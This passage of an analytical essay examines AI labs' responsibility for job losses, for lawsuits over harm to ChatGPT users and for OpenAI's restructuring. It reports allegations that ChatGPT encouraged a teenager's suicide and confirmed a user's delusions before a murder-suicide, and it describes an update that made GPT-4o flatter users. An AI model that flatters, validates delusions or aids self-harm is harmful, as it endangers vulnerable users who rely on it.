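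The French economists also compared about 6,000 individual firms, of which nearly 600 reported heavy use of AI in early 2026. Since late 2022, these firms had hired young people less than the others had, but their total employment was not significantly different. Comparing firms comes closer to the insurer's decision than ranking occupations does. The weakness of the firm comparison is that the survey measured AI use only in 2026, well after the hiring gap opened. Firms that were already cutting back on juniors may have gone on to adopt AI, and the researchers don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

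In Canada, by contrast, a Statistics Canada study of labour force surveys up to August 2026 found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased departures (HeadTopics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*). Between the six months before ChatGPT and the six months before August 2026, the hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with low exposure to AI. It fell less, from 3.2% to 3%, in jobs where AI could more easily substitute for people. In coding jobs the rate dropped from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, and co-author Tahsin Mehdi suspects that firms hired too many people then.

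This qualifies the American result but does not refute it, because the Canadian age band is much wider than 22 to 25, and a change confined to the first job after university could easily go undetected in it. The Bank of Canada has also found that since 2019 unemployed people in highly exposed occupations have had more trouble finding work than those in less exposed ones, although the rates at which people lose or leave jobs have stayed about equal. Its governor, Tiff Macklem, said that "we may be seeing some early evidence" that AI is reducing entry-level jobs in some occupations, as quoted in Global News' *‘Not a magic wand’*.

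Young workers may not be the main losers. IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026) reports on a study by the credit insurer Coface and a French jobs observatory, which found a shortfall at every level of experience in vacancies registered with France's public employment service. In the third quarter of 2026, growth in vacancies since ChatGPT's release was 12.4% lower in occupations with an extra ten points of exposure to AI than in others in the same sector. The equivalent figures were 10.8% in Germany and 10.2% in Sweden. The shortfall was about 14% for jobs needing less than a year's experience and 16% for those needing more than four, a difference that could be chance. Fewer vacancies may not mean fewer hires, because employers may be recruiting in other ways, and this study can't isolate AI's contribution either.

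Based on the evidence as a whole, I think AI is more likely than not reducing some entry-level hiring.

All these studies rate occupations by what AI could do in them. They are much less informative about how many jobs are involved, and they can't show whose AI is involved, because an occupation's score is the same whether an office uses Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or nothing. Clubic's *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l’IA* explains that the French researchers had agents running on Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, score 16,740 workplace skills, and that they warn an exposed occupation may even gain jobs if AI lowers its costs and opens new markets.

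To trace lost hiring to one lab, a researcher would need to know when each employer adopted AI, which model its software ran on, and how many people it would have hired without AI. Some software switches between several labs' models from one request to the next. Comparing adopters with other firms helps estimate how many people they would have hired, but early adopters differ from other firms in ways that also affect hiring.

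### What the labs say, and what they publish

In the starkest forecast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. He said that companies and governments were playing down the danger, and he repeated the forecast about entry-level jobs in a January 2026 essay. The period he gave runs to 2030, so payroll figures up to June 2026 don't disprove his forecast, but they show nothing close to a change on that scale.

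Anthropic's own research is less alarming. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's blog, summarises a March 2026 study by the company that found only a small and statistically insignificant difference in unemployment between exposed and unexposed workers. The study also found a 14% fall in the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 moved into exposed jobs, but this was only marginally significant. Because the study covers the past, its findings are compatible with forecasts of heavy job losses. Still, sceptics suspect that talk of a jobs catastrophe is partly a sales pitch, since employers would pay a lot for a product that could replace half their junior staff. Amodei's proposal to tax his own industry counts against this, though it would cost Anthropic nothing unless Congress acted.

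The company's more useful contribution is the Anthropic Economic Index, which it started in February 2025. Anthropic matches anonymised conversations with Claude to a US government list of the tasks that make up each occupation, then estimates how often users hand the task over and how often they ask for help with it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used these figures to compare automation with assistance, so outsiders have already used a lab's data to test whether its kind of product is eliminating jobs. The index covers only one company's users, relies on Claude to sort the conversations, and measures shares of conversations rather than numbers of jobs. Anthropic also decides what goes into it and could stop publishing it.

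OpenAI has concentrated on helping workers adapt. In September 2025 it announced a jobs platform to match employers with people who have AI skills, and a plan to certify 10 million Americans in those skills by 2030, with Walmart among its partners. The training also teaches people to use the kind of product OpenAI sells. It may well help a clerk whose job is changing, but it does less for a graduate whose first job no longer exists, which is the problem the American and French figures suggest.

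In December 2025, *Wired* reported that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left amid complaints that the company was becoming reluctant to publish unflattering findings. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message to colleagues that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocacy arm. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in an internal memo that the company should not avoid hard subjects, but that it has to build solutions as well as publish research because it puts AI into the world. A spokesman said the team did rigorous work and that OpenAI had widened the team's scope since hiring its first chief economist.

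Kwon's reply describes a company's job fairly but answers the complaint poorly. The question was whether OpenAI held back results that might hurt it, not whether it should build solutions. Outsiders can't tell whether it did without seeing the unpublished work. OpenAI lost some staff and some trust over the episode, but no one had the power to make it open its files.

### Splitting the bill by market share

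Courts have dealt with a version of this problem, where people are harmed by an industry's product and can't tell which company made it. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), Judith Sindell sued makers of DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors had prescribed to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. She had developed tumours and blamed the DES her mother took. About 200 companies had made the drug, and decades later she couldn't find out which one had made her mother's pills. The California Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that if she sued companies that together had a substantial share of the market, each would have to pay damages in proportion to its market share unless it could prove that it hadn't made those pills. Lawyers call this market-share liability.

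A hypothetical case shows how it would apply to the insurance clerks. Insurers across one state hire 1,000 fewer trainees than expected, and each person who misses out loses $20,000 before finding similar work, for a total loss of $20 million. Four labs supply the models behind the insurers' software. Lab A processes 50% of the text and owes $10 million, B processes 30% and owes $6 million, C processes 15% and owes $3 million, and D processes 5% and owes $1 million. If D is abroad and the court can't reach it, the claimants collect $19 million.

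Almost every number in this calculation is open to dispute. If higher interest rates account for half of the lost hiring, the total falls to $10 million. A single control for education can also change the result substantially, as the American estimates showed. Each company's share depends on what the court counts. If B charges more and earns 45% of the revenue, counting revenue raises its bill from $6 million to $9 million. Such a difference is plausible, since ChatGPT has many more users than Claude but Anthropic takes in more money than OpenAI.

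DES was also the same drug whoever made it, so a company's share of sales was a decent measure of the risk it had created. AI products differ, so A's model might mostly help clerks while D's settles claims with no clerk involved, and A would still pay ten times as much as D. New York's highest court refused to apply market shares to handgun makers in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), partly because guns aren't identical and their makers sold them in different ways.

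A worse problem is that the harmed workers can't be identified either. Sindell knew that she had been harmed and lacked only the name of the company. But if 5,000 people applied for the insurers' jobs, nobody can say which 1,000 of them would have got the missing posts. Sharing the $20 million equally would give each applicant $4,000, and most of the money would go to people the insurers would have turned down anyway.

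Sindell also accused the drug companies of selling a drug without properly testing it or warning of its dangers. Selling an insurer software that works is not a comparable wrong, and courts don't normally compensate people for losses caused by lawful competition. Market-share liability helps a court decide which wrongdoer pays, but it can't establish that anyone did wrong. A system that charged every lab by its share regardless of fault would in effect be a tax, and legislators can design a better tax than judges can.

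### Counting, taxing and sharing

The most modest proposal is to collect data on how AI affects jobs. In November 2025 the senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, and the Senate sent it to committee. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many vacant posts they had decided not to fill. The figures on unfilled posts would be the most valuable, because that is where the studies find the change.

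Employers would still have to say what caused each decision, and they have reasons to overstate or understate AI's role. New York State added a question about automation to its mass-layoff notices in March 2025, and in the first few months no employer answered yes. The insurer might truthfully say that it cut its intake because its workload had fallen. Since the bill puts the duty on employers, the reports would describe employers' decisions, and the labs would not have to explain anything.

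A tax on AI revenue would not require anyone to establish which job losses AI caused. Amodei suggested to Axios that perhaps 3% of the revenue from AI models should go to the government for redistribution. Anthropic and OpenAI together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so at that rate a 3% levy on both would raise about $3.2 billion a year, or less than $10 for each American. The levy would apply equally to a hospital that uses AI to catch more cancers and an insurer that uses it to avoid hiring, while an employer running a freely downloadable model on its own computers would pay nothing. Anthropic included taxes on AI use in a list of policy ideas it published in October 2025, mostly in case disruption turns out to be severe.

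Public funds would share the gains by giving people a stake in the companies. In a 2021 essay, Altman proposed that the United States tax large companies 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares. The shares would go into a national fund, along with the proceeds of a land tax, and the fund would pay every adult. At the valuations of late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI alone would hand over shares worth nearly $69 billion a year, more than twenty times what the 3% levy would raise. Existing shareholders would object to losing 2.5% of their holding every year. A fund that owned much of the AI industry would also give the government a reason to treat the industry leniently.

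A fund or a tax could compensate people whom no court could identify. But a lab would pay the same whether it designed its products to replace junior staff or to train them, so neither measure would make the lab justify its decisions.

### Whether governments should answer instead

Many economists and most companies would say that labour markets are the government's job. A lab can't set interest rates, run schools or pay unemployment benefit. Friedman's objection applies strongly, since a lab that withheld a useful model to protect clerks' jobs would be setting employment policy for the whole country. Machines have been changing jobs for two centuries, and DG Trésor notes that in earlier technological revolutions new jobs made up for those that disappeared.

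Trade policy offers a precedent. From 1962 the United States paid for training and income support for workers who lost their jobs to imports, without requiring importers to justify themselves. The programme also shows the weakness of relying on governments, because Congress let it lapse in 2022 and workers laid off after that could no longer apply.

The case for governments is convincing on the overall level of employment but less convincing on information. Governments can see payrolls and vacancies, but not which tasks businesses are giving to AI or how quickly that is changing. The labs can see at least some of this, and sooner. An official deciding in 2027 whether to expand apprenticeships would learn more from every lab's usage figures, broken down by industry and task, than from employers' opinions about why they hired fewer people. At present each lab chooses what to release. A legal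 duty to give those figures to statistical agencies would cost the labs little compared with a tax, and it wouldn't require anyone to prove that a lab had destroyed jobs.

The labs also try to influence the rules that governments would use. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is among the main donors to Leading the Future, a political group that started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and opposes much state regulation of AI. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that backs candidates who favour stronger safeguards. Neither group is chiefly about jobs, and companies are entitled to argue for the laws they want. But if a lab or its president spends money to influence what governments may do about AI, the lab can't answer a question about its effects on work by saying that the matter is for governments alone. People can reasonably ask what the lab knew about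 those effects when it took its position, and whether it published what it knew.

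## Lawsuits over harm to ChatGPT users

Attribution means showing that a particular company's product or decision caused a particular harm. This is easier for parents who sue OpenAI over a child's death than for someone who missed out on a trainee job and can't tell whose AI was responsible, if any was. The parents know which product the child used and often have a record of the conversations, which settles much of the question. They still have to prove that the conversations contributed to the death.

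### The Raine family's suit

Adam Raine, a Californian high school student, died by suicide in April 2025 at 16. On August 26 his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco. They allege that ChatGPT became their son's confidant, encouraged him and helped him plan his death. They say that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that the company never ended a conversation or alerted anyone. They also point out that OpenAI blocks requests for copyrighted material. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they allege that it chose not to use the same technology for conversations about self-harm.

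The Raines' most specific allegation is about how OpenAI tested GPT-4o, the model Adam used. When OpenAI tested it with single questions about self-harm instructions, all of its answers were acceptable. In later tests with several rounds of conversation, 73.5% were. The Raines infer that OpenAI had checked the model almost entirely on one-off questions, although it had built a product for long conversations.

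OpenAI's lawyers responded in court that November that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). They said that Adam had shown risk factors for several years before he used the chatbot, and that it had directed him more than 100 times to crisis services and people he trusted. They also blamed his "misuse" of the product. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that OpenAI's terms prohibited asking ChatGPT for advice about self-harm. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

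The terms of use are a weak moral defence, since such a rule won't stop a 16-year-old in crisis. The 100 referrals are a more serious point, but they also suggest that OpenAI's systems repeatedly detected the danger while the conversations continued. Which of these matters more depends on the full transcripts. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the family quoted the chats selectively and that the company gave them to the court under seal. The family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

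### What the plaintiffs have to prove

In early 2026 a judge coordinated twelve lawsuits over harm to ChatGPT users in San Francisco. By December 1 there were 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Plaintiffs' lawyers had told the court in July to expect 50 or more. In *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026), Swift expected the litigation to last years. No one has reported a verdict in any of the cases.

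Most of the families rely on product liability, the law that makes manufacturers pay for injuries from unsafe products. To prove defective design in California, a family can show that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that the risks of the design outweighed its benefits. The defect must also have been a substantial factor in the death, though it need not have been the only cause, so Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts don't by themselves defeat his parents' claim. The claim fails if he would have died anyway, which is why OpenAI stresses his history.

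To win their claim for failure to warn, the Raines must show that OpenAI knew or could have known of a danger and didn't give an adequate warning. They must also persuade the jury that a warning would have changed what happened. They say it would have led them to monitor or prevent Adam's use of ChatGPT.

Negligence concerns how carefully the company behaved. The plaintiff must show that OpenAI owed a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused the injury. Evidence of a rushed launch helps only if more testing would have found the fault that caused the injury.

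Courts have to decide causation separately for each person harmed. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, after conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his delusions about her. Her estate sued in state court and his in federal court, and OpenAI argued that the federal suit duplicated the state one. Judge Richard Seeborg let both continue in April 2026. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, he reasoned that whether the chatbot's design caused her death and whether it caused his are not necessarily the same question. He did not rule on whether either claim was true.

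OpenAI may also have defences unrelated to causation. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from liability for what other people post, and the First Amendment protects speech. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* explains that in suits against social media companies, judges have separated claims about users' posts, which Section 230 bars, from claims about the company's own design. That distinction should help families suing over a chatbot, because the chatbot writes its own answers. But courts haven't settled whether a chatbot is a "product". In a Florida case against the chatbot company Character Technologies, a judge let the design and warning claims proceed in May 2025 without deciding that question, and the parties later settled.

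### A million people a week

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". ChatGPT then had roughly 800 million weekly users, according to The Decoder, so the estimate implied about 1.2 million people. At today's 1.2 billion users, the same rate would give 1.8 million, but OpenAI warned that its estimate might change materially.

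Some of those 1.2 million were probably not at risk. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose that 0.1% of users, or 800,000 people, were planning suicide, and that the system detected 90% of them, or 720,000. If it also wrongly flagged just 0.06% of everyone else, or about 480,000 people, the total would be 1.2 million. Two in five of those flagged would be false alarms, and the system would have missed 80,000 people who were in danger.

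The estimate can't show whether ChatGPT makes anyone suicidal. About one American adult in twenty reports serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so a service this large would have many conversations about suicide even if it did no harm. Some people may turn to it because they are already desperate, and it may help some of them. Measuring its effect would mean comparing similar people who did and didn't use it, or who used different versions. OpenAI could try to compare versions using its own records, but outsiders can't.

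The estimate does bear on what OpenAI knew. A company that estimates there are millions of these conversations can't easily argue that a later death in similar circumstances was unforeseeable. Adam Raine died six months before OpenAI published the figure, so his parents' lawyers will presumably want to know when the company first made such an estimate.

OpenAI also reported that its updated model met its standards in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. The 9% failure rate doesn't apply to the 1.2 million, because OpenAI chose test conversations that models were likely to handle badly. Clinicians who graded responses agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. The improvement is encouraging, but the test measured ChatGPT's answers, not what happened to the people who read them.

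### The states

The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have blocked OpenAI's plan to change its corporate structure, wrote to the company in early September 2025. "The recent deaths are unacceptable", they said, citing Adam Raine and the killing in Connecticut. The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about 'serious concerns' with ChatGPT's safety* reports that they asked for more information about the company's precautions. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, wanted a response in days or weeks but left it to OpenAI to decide how to make ChatGPT safer. That December, 42 attorneys general sent demands to companies across the industry, including Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*.

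On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI over safety risks (Los Angeles Times, *'People are getting hurt'*, 2026). Florida's ten counts include deceptive practices, negligence and public nuisance, and the state wants to hold Altman personally liable. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that these states shared lawyers and that large parts of their complaints are identical. Texas sued the same month, and California followed in November, mainly over a hacking incident.

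The states' main claim is that OpenAI told the public ChatGPT was safe when it wasn't. This is easier to prove than a wrongful death, because a state seeking penalties for deception generally has to show that the company's statements were likely to mislead consumers, not that its product caused a death. Deaths and injuries serve as evidence that the statements were false. If the state wants compensation for particular people, it also has to connect the deception to their losses.

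The way a court counts violations could affect the size of the penalty more than any single death. Florida seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). The maximum would be $500,000 if a court counted 50 misleading statements, but $10 billion if it counted one violation for each of a million users in the state.

The eight states also use OpenAI's safety mission against it. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states describe its nonprofit status and an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research as part of a façade. These points make good rhetoric, but a parent deciding whether to let a child use ChatGPT is more likely to have relied on the age rating, which the states also call misleading.

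OpenAI said in October that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it, according to KSL. Responding to Texas, it asked for standards that apply to the whole industry, "not just one company" (FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*). That is a reasonable point about policy, but it doesn't address a charge that OpenAI made false statements about its own product. No court has yet found the eight states' allegations to be true.

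### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the local secondary school. The province sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco on September 21, alleging negligence, a defective product and "aiding and abetting a mass shooting". Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge* reports that the province wants OpenAI to pay for a new school, among other costs.

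OpenAI had flagged the killer's account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence. The province alleges that reviewers saw a credible risk and recommended telling the authorities, but that company leaders decided the case didn't meet their threshold. OpenAI closed the account, and the killer opened another. Altman later apologised for not alerting the police, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'*.

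On November 18 OpenAI told the federal court overseeing suits about the shooting that it shouldn't have a psychotherapist's duty to warn authorities of credible threats (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). California has imposed such a duty on therapists since *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a case about a patient who killed a woman after telling his psychologist that he intended to.

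A therapist knows the patient and is trained to judge the danger. OpenAI has over a billion users, and if it had to report every alarming message, it would send the police to many people who pose no threat, such as novelists and angry teenagers. This is a good argument against a duty to detect every threat, but it is much less convincing if, as the province alleges, human reviewers had already read the conversations and recommended a referral.

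Even if OpenAI had such a duty, the province would have to show that a call to the police would have prevented the shooting. It says that one call "could have prevented the tragedy". The shooting came about eight months after OpenAI flagged the account, so a jury would have to decide what the police would have done and whether that would have stopped the killer. OpenAI gave the chat logs to the police after the shooting but refused to show them to the province, which has asked the court to order their release.

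### What OpenAI changed, and when

OpenAI made several changes to ChatGPT in 2025. The table sets each beside the pressure that came before it.

| Date | What OpenAI did | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Late April 2025 | Withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users | Users had complained publicly for several days |
| Early August 2025 | Added reminders to take breaks | The press had reported on users with delusions |
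| August 26, 2025 | Listed safeguards it hoped to improve | The Raines sued the same day |
| September 2, 2025 | Announced parental controls and a 120-day plan | The Raines had sued a week earlier |
| Late September 2025 | Launched parental controls | Two attorneys general had written, and a federal inquiry into chatbots and children had begun |
| October 2025 | Updated its main model's handling of distress | The same suit, letter and inquiry were pending |
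| December 2025 | Added a "red line" on violence to its rules for models, according to British Columbia | Seven more people or families had sued in November, and 42 attorneys general wrote that month |

Public complaints came first, in April, and news reports followed in early August, with no lawsuit or regulator involved. OpenAI withdrew the April update within days but kept GPT-4o itself in the product. Withdrawing the update was easy because the company could restore the previous version. OpenAI admitted that the update had made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous". The update came out about two weeks after Adam Raine died, so it can't have contributed to his death.

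OpenAI announced parental controls for teenagers' accounts after the Raines sued and two days before the attorneys general sent their letter, although the attorneys general also met its lawyers that week. The letter may have made OpenAI deliver the controls faster. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that the company promised "a focused effort" to launch as many of its improvements as possible that year. The timing is consistent with the suit prompting the announcement but doesn't prove it, because OpenAI may already have been working on these features. The news also covered the suit on the day the Raines filed it, so nobody can separate the effect of the legal threat from that of the headlines.

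Parental controls wouldn't have helped most of the people whose families sued next. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five wrongful death claims among eight early cases, and three of the five people who died were adults, aged 23, 26 and 48. In February 2026, OpenAI said in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that it would soon let adults name a trusted contact, who would be notified when the user might need support. This can help a person in distress only if they have already chosen a contact.

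The Raines also asked the court to make OpenAI automatically end conversations about suicide methods and submit to quarterly audits by an independent monitor. OpenAI's 2025 announcements included neither measure. The company has adopted safeguards that it can design and measure itself, but a court could require outside checks on whether they work.

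## OpenAI's charitable mission and its change of structure

In September 2025, two attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the deaths of ChatGPT users. They had a power over OpenAI that bereaved families lacked, because a charity still controlled it and it could hardly go ahead with its planned new structure if they objected. A charity must by law pursue the purpose in its founding documents, and a state official can take it to court if it strays, whereas an ordinary company can rewrite its mission statement whenever it likes.

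### From charity to public benefit corporation

Altman, Musk, Brockman and several researchers set up OpenAI as a Delaware nonprofit in December 2015. It had no shareholders and relied on donations, including about $38 million from Musk. By 2019 its leaders had decided that donations would never pay for the computing power they wanted, so they created a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control. They called it "capped-profit" because investors' returns were limited, to 100 times their money for the earliest ones, and anything beyond the limit went to the nonprofit. OpenAI advised investors to think of their money in the spirit of a donation.

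In November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired Altman, saying without further detail that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had fired him left the board. The board had been entitled to fire him, and nobody challenged the decision in court, but it was reversed because the staff and investors could do without those directors more easily than without Altman.

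Investors then wanted a more conventional company. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would turn the money into debt unless it restructured, according to Gioino's *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (2026). That December it proposed moving the business into a public benefit corporation, with the nonprofit keeping some shares and running charitable projects. The nonprofit would no longer have overseen the business (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had already opened a review, and California's, Rob Bonta, was investigating.

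Opposition grew in the spring of 2025. A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect the charity's assets. In an open letter, former OpenAI employees and independent experts asked both attorneys general to block the plan (Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*). In May OpenAI gave way and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, though ten days later it told Bonta that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" (OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025)). The cause of this change is much clearer than the cause of ChatGPT's parental controls, where it is hard to say whether lawsuits or headlines led OpenAI to act. Jennings said OpenAI changed its plan after "engagement and prompting" from her and Bonta, and OpenAI mentioned its talks with their offices when it announced the change.

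The final deal closed on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new public benefit corporation and Microsoft about 27%. Employees and other investors held the rest. Altman said the same day that a stock market listing was "the most likely path", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported.

The deal also abolished the caps on investors' profits. Suppose, as a simplification, that the old caps would have let investors and employees take $2 trillion. If OpenAI eventually paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have got nothing under the old terms and would get $260 billion under the new ones. If OpenAI paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have got $8 trillion under the old terms and would get $2.6 trillion now. It would get the same amount under either set of terms if the total payout were about $2.7 trillion. The nonprofit therefore gained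 a share it can use sooner, but gave up most of the money it would have received if OpenAI became as powerful as its founders expected.

### Who can enforce a charity's purpose

A widow leaves her farm to a charity that looks after retired horses. The directors sell half of it cheaply to a friend, who builds houses. The horses can't sue, and the neighbours who liked to see them have suffered no loss that a court would recognise. If everyone who cared about horses could sue, the charity would spend its money on lawyers. The law therefore makes the attorney general, who can demand records and ask a court to undo the sale or remove the directors, responsible for enforcing the charity's purpose on the public's behalf.

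OpenAI's nonprofit is in the same position, except that its beneficiaries are the whole human race. Jennings's office says she represents "all of humanity" under Delaware law. California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in the state, even those incorporated elsewhere. A ChatGPT subscriber can sue OpenAI for injuring or deceiving her, but not for putting profit before its charitable purpose. Critics who think it has done so can only write to the attorney general.

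If OpenAI had been founded as a public benefit corporation, nobody would have had this role. Its directors would have had a duty to the public, but the board of such a company decides how much weight to give the public's interests, as the Tufts scholar Alnoor Ebrahim explains in an article reprinted in Claims Journal (2026). In Delaware, only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Large shareholders are unlikely to complain that a company puts too much weight on profit.

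Critics thought Attorneys General Bonta and Jennings chose the wrong way to protect OpenAI's charity. LAist reports that EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits, wanted OpenAI to hand its assets to an independent charity. Its precedent was Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that became a commercial one in the 1990s. State regulators required it to give its value, more than $3 billion, to two new foundations. An independent charity would have had no ties to OpenAI's business and no say in how OpenAI built AI. Bonta and Jennings kept the charity's say over the business but left largely the same people in charge of both. The Blue Cross solution would clearly be better if a charity's only job were to give money away, but the choice is harder for OpenAI because its purpose concerns how the technology turns out.

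An attorney general is also an elected politician, responsible for the interests of one state. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta listed three gains: OpenAI would use charitable assets for their intended purpose, prioritise safety, and stay in California. Staying in California greatly benefits the state's jobs and tax revenue but does very little for the rest of humanity.

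### What OpenAI agreed to

The restructuring agreements set out the conditions on which the two attorneys general allowed the deal. Bonta's conditions are in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which both sides signed. Jennings's are in a statement of no objection with nearly the same terms.

Under the most important one, the company's board must consider only the mission when it decides safety and security issues, not shareholders' financial interests. Suppose OpenAI has finished a model, its testers want six more weeks to test it, and the delay would cost $2 billion in sales. The directors of an ordinary company could weigh the $2 billion against the risk of a scandal. The directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation would have to balance it against the public interest, but OpenAI's directors may not consider the shareholders' loss.

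That rule is stricter than anything the law requires of OpenAI's rivals, but it has two gaps. First, a director might sincerely argue that releasing the model on time serves the mission, because OpenAI needs the $2 billion for safety research or because a less careful lab would otherwise win the customers. Money would then count in the decision as a means to the mission, and a court would struggle to tell whether the director was sincere or motivated by greed. Second, the agreement doesn't define "safety and security issues". If managers treat a launch date as a commercial matter, the rule may never apply to it.

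The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board and oversees how the whole company develops and releases models. It can order safeguards and halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk rules would allow it. The agreement also promises the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety, to be set out in a nonpublic contract that Bonta receives. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, may not join the company's board but can attend its meetings and has access to the same information as its directors.

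When the agreement took effect, Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the company's board. The nonprofit had a year to find a second director who would serve only the charity. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training, given partly by the company's chief compliance officer, on putting their duties to the mission ahead of private interests.

OpenAI must also keep publishing its 2018 Charter, including the promise to stop competing with a like-minded rival that nears AGI first. California's version requires OpenAI to publish the Charter, which "describes the principles" it will use to carry out the mission, while Jennings's office lists using those principles among the commitments. Under either wording, OpenAI would decide whether a rival shared its values, and the Charter leaves the details to agreements made case by case. If Anthropic were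 a year from AGI and ahead of OpenAI, Altman could say that he doubted Anthropic's values and keep competing. An attorney general could dispute that but would find it hard to prove him wrong.

OpenAI's company must publish a report at least once a year showing progress towards the mission. This goes further than Delaware law, which requires public benefit corporations only to give shareholders a statement every two years, although Ebrahim writes that they owe the public an annual report.

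Only the state can enforce the agreement. Disputes between California and OpenAI would go to San Francisco's Superior Court. The agreement lists no penalties and ends only if both sides consent. The nonprofit must give Bonta 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's control or stated mission, which gives him time to sue but not a veto. He promised not to object on the condition that OpenAI had given him accurate information and left out nothing important, so he could reopen the matter if it hadn't.

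### The word "safely"

A few weeks after the deal, OpenAI's nonprofit released the tax filing that no longer included the word "safely". News reports made the change look larger than it was. The word appears only in the 2022 and 2023 filings in Gioino's own list of the texts, although she writes that it had been in every previous filing. Earlier filings used the phrase "safe" AI technology, at first for something OpenAI wanted to "help the world build" and, as Willison points out, by 2021 for something it would build itself. The commitment to safety had therefore grown firmer for several years before it was dropped.

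Ebrahim, who first noticed the deletion, argues that it and the new structure "explicitly signal" that OpenAI now puts its profits above the safety of its products. He calls the company a test case for how society oversees organisations that could do both enormous good and catastrophic harm. OpenAI says its words have changed over the years "to serve the same goal", benefiting humanity, and it still mentions safety when it describes the mission on its website. It has a point about continuity, since the sentence in the filing is essentially the one in the 2018 Charter.

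OpenAI's legal duty comes from the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which the California agreement refers to when it defines the mission. Deleting a word from a tax form does not amend the certificate, so neither side's argument has much to do with that duty. The agreements also partly address Ebrahim's worry about holding the boards to account, because they cover safety at length and Bonta and Jennings can enforce them.

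His concern does apply to the rule about safety decisions. Directors must judge those decisions by the mission alone, and OpenAI now states that mission as ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. A director could support a fast release because they think it will cure diseases sooner. The old wording, "safely benefits humanity", would have made that argument a little harder.

### Musk v. Altman

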